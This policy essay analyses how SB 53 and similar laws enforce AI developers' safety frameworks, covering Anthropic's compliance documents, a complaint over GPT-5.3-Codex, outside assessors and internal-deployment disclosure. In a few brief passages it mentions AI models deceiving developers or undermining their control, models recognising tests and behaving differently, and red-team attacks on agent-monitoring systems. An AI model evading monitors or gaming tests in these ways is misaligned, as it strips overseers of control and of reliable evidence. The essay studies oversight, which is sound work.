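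This gives companies a strong reason to keep investors informed, and may help explain why Anthropic amended its prospectus as its view of the automated research threshold changed. But the law penalises inaccurate statements rather than dangerous conduct, so a company that honestly tells investors it has abandoned a safety target is better protected than one that keeps the target and exaggerates its progress. A sincere goal isn't false just because the company misses it, although it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that make success unlikely.

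### Two opposed predictions

Supporters of enforcement expect it to make targets more credible, because developers can now be penalized for breaking them. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying that developers would have to be publicly accountable for their commitments "or face monetary penalties".

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. At its latest reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. A court might find several violations in one episode, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

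The law may do more by making a breach easier to detect than by fining the developer for it. In the stop-rule example used earlier, a developer gains 30 by breaking its rule and loses trust worth 45 if outsiders notice. If they have a 50% chance of noticing, its expected loss is 22.5, so it breaks the rule. A fine of 1 for a detected breach raises the expected loss only to 23, so the developer still breaks the rule. Raising the chance of detection to 70% brings the expected loss to 31.5 without any fine, so the developer keeps the rule.

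SB 53 contains some measures that could help expose violations. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. When a developer releases a model, it must also summarise what it did to follow its framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

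The opposite prediction is that developers will promise less. Suppose a developer gains 5 from publishing an ambitious target, which it has a 40% chance of missing. If it loses 10 by missing, its expected loss is 4, so publishing is worthwhile. If legal liability raises the loss from a miss to 20, the expected loss is 8, and the developer will prefer a modest target that it has only a 5% chance of missing. Its chance of compliance rises from 60% to 95% because it is aiming lower, so a regulator who looked only at compliance rates would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

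Developers could also say less about danger. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption weakens this argument, and the required reports limit how much a company can leave unsaid, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against speaking frankly in interviews.

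The lack of an exemption for honest failures to follow a framework matters more. A developer that tries hard to meet an ambitious commitment and fails has still broken its framework. It can avoid that risk by keeping the commitment in a voluntary document or by leaving the decision to its own judgement.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic separated its legal compliance framework from its voluntary safety policy. In December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that may exceed or differ from legal requirements.

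| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Anthropic's document for legal compliance | Voluntary |
| Main contents | Risk tiers and safeguards for cyberattacks, weapons, and sabotage or loss of control; security of model weights; response to incidents | Capability thresholds, planned safeguards, risk reports with outside review, recommendations for the industry |
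| Limits on developing or using a model internally | No binding ones, according to a critic | Two conditional promises to delay development |
| Record of changes | A changelog, but the first three versions are no longer on the site that hosted them | A changelog, and redlines for five revisions |

The critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the scaling policy. If he is right about internal use, the division between the two documents fits the prediction that companies keep their most demanding promises out of legally binding documents. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, but a company can describe how it assesses a risk without promising to stop at any particular point. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied by defending both the compliance framework and the changes to the scaling policy because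 the company needs flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

Zhu found that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy moved its promises of security audits into a compliance document, which probably made them easier to enforce. Anthropic's account of the rewrite didn't mention the move, so a reader might have thought the promises had been dropped.

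The documents also share some definitions. In July 2026, Anthropic changed the compliance framework's threshold for automated research to match the one in its scaling policy. Its decision in November that it had met the policy's threshold may therefore have legal consequences too, depending on what the framework requires once that threshold is met.

A company may have reasons other than avoiding liability for publishing a separate document. Regulators require particular contents and deadlines, and Anthropic may want to revise its recommendations for the industry without rewriting a legal filing. But when companies split their promises between documents, outsiders need to know which one contains the promise they are relying on.

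SB 53 didn't stop Anthropic from openly dropping its unconditional pause commitment two months after publishing its compliance framework. When it published that framework, the company said the law ensured that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments to transparency later, which is too strong if it extends to everything in a safety framework. Revisions also haven't clearly become easier to follow. By Zhu's strict measure, developers' accounts failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign of improvement.

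### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as High. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving its developers or undermining their control, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

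OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company interpreted it as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on indirect ones. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

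The dispute is about what the framework required and whether the indirect tests were good enough. Before SB 53, OpenAI's own reading would have settled this in practice. Now the Attorney General can ask a court to decide. That should make clear promises more credible, but a company that wants a legal defence also has more to gain from vague ones.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By late 2026, no lawsuit or penalty over the complaint, or under SB 53 more generally, appears to have become public. The lack of public action doesn't show that OpenAI complied or that nobody is investigating. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers only since August, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

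California's first official reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints are due from January 2027. They will contain only anonymous totals, so readers won't be able to tell which company broke a promise. It is also too early to know whether any of these laws has made AI safer, because catastrophes are rare, the laws are new, and developers changed many of their practices in 2026 for other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face.

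### Listing every changed commitment

A law could require companies to list material changes, as Zhu recommends. The EU's AI Office receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could start comparing versions itself without a new law.

Listing changes takes little work, but a company could technically comply by marking hundreds of edits and leaving readers to find the important ones. The duty would also make it easier to see when developers weaken a commitment, which gives them another reason to write commitments so loose that they never need weakening. Readers also need the old text to check a list of changes. In its compliance framework, Anthropic already promises a changelog with justifications, but the framework's first three versions were unavailable when Zhu looked for them. A duty to list changes would therefore work better if developers also had to keep old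 versions public.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could address the lack of verification more directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to what its own safety researchers have. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack and couldn't question the model involved.

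Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board and eventually to a government body.

Volunteering for an outside assessment takes staff time, raises the risk of leaking trade secrets, and creates legal exposure. An evaluator's finding that a company had ignored its framework could be used as evidence against it under SB 53, so the companies that have strayed furthest from their frameworks have the least reason to volunteer. This is an argument for making assessments compulsory. Illinois' SB 315 partly does this by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance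 with its rules on frameworks. The EU Code requires qualified outside evaluators to test models, but these tests reveal more about a model than about whether its developer kept its commitments.

Even very good access may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well when a company is withholding information, but becomes less effective when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. The paper compares only six systems of oversight, all rated by Rost alone, and acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as capable AI. The argument applies mainly to promises about how a model will behave. An auditor can still check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, even if the model behaved unusually well during them.

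### Disclosure about models used internally

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the EU Code requires model reports to describe internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the law nor the code specifies exactly what to disclose.

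Under one proposal, developers would report on capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would disclose how long its models work without human direction and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. These figures would help a regulator judge whether the promises about internal use in the developer's framework still match how the company works.

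Publishing them could also help rivals copy a company's methods, or show attackers and misbehaving models how to avoid its safeguards. News that one company had moved much more of its computing power to internal research might lead others to do the same, as in the race models discussed earlier. The paper therefore recommends publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. That would help with enforcement, but the public would still have to rely on someone else's judgement.

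### Minimum content set by law

None of these remedies stops a developer from setting easy targets. A law could prevent this by specifying some of the thresholds, the tests for them and the safeguards they require. Developers would then gain less by moving ambitious promises into a voluntary document, because the compulsory one would still have to meet a minimum standard.

The existing rules mostly set minimum requirements for the subjects companies must cover and the procedures they must follow. The EU Code goes furthest, requiring a state-of-the-art framework and outside evaluators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. The "state of the art" can rise as methods improve, but companies and regulators may disagree about what it means at any given time.

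A more exact standard is easier to enforce but goes out of date faster. Anthropic argues that rules should be flexible because today's technical methods may soon make little sense, and its own trouble measuring the pace of AI research supports this. A minimum standard that is too low can also backfire if other companies in the supply chain rely on it and do less themselves. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by specifying in law the actions developers must take, such as completing named kinds of test before using a model internally, and letting a technical regulator update the details. The regulator would need the expertise to keep up with the companies and the independence to refuse their requests for easier tests.
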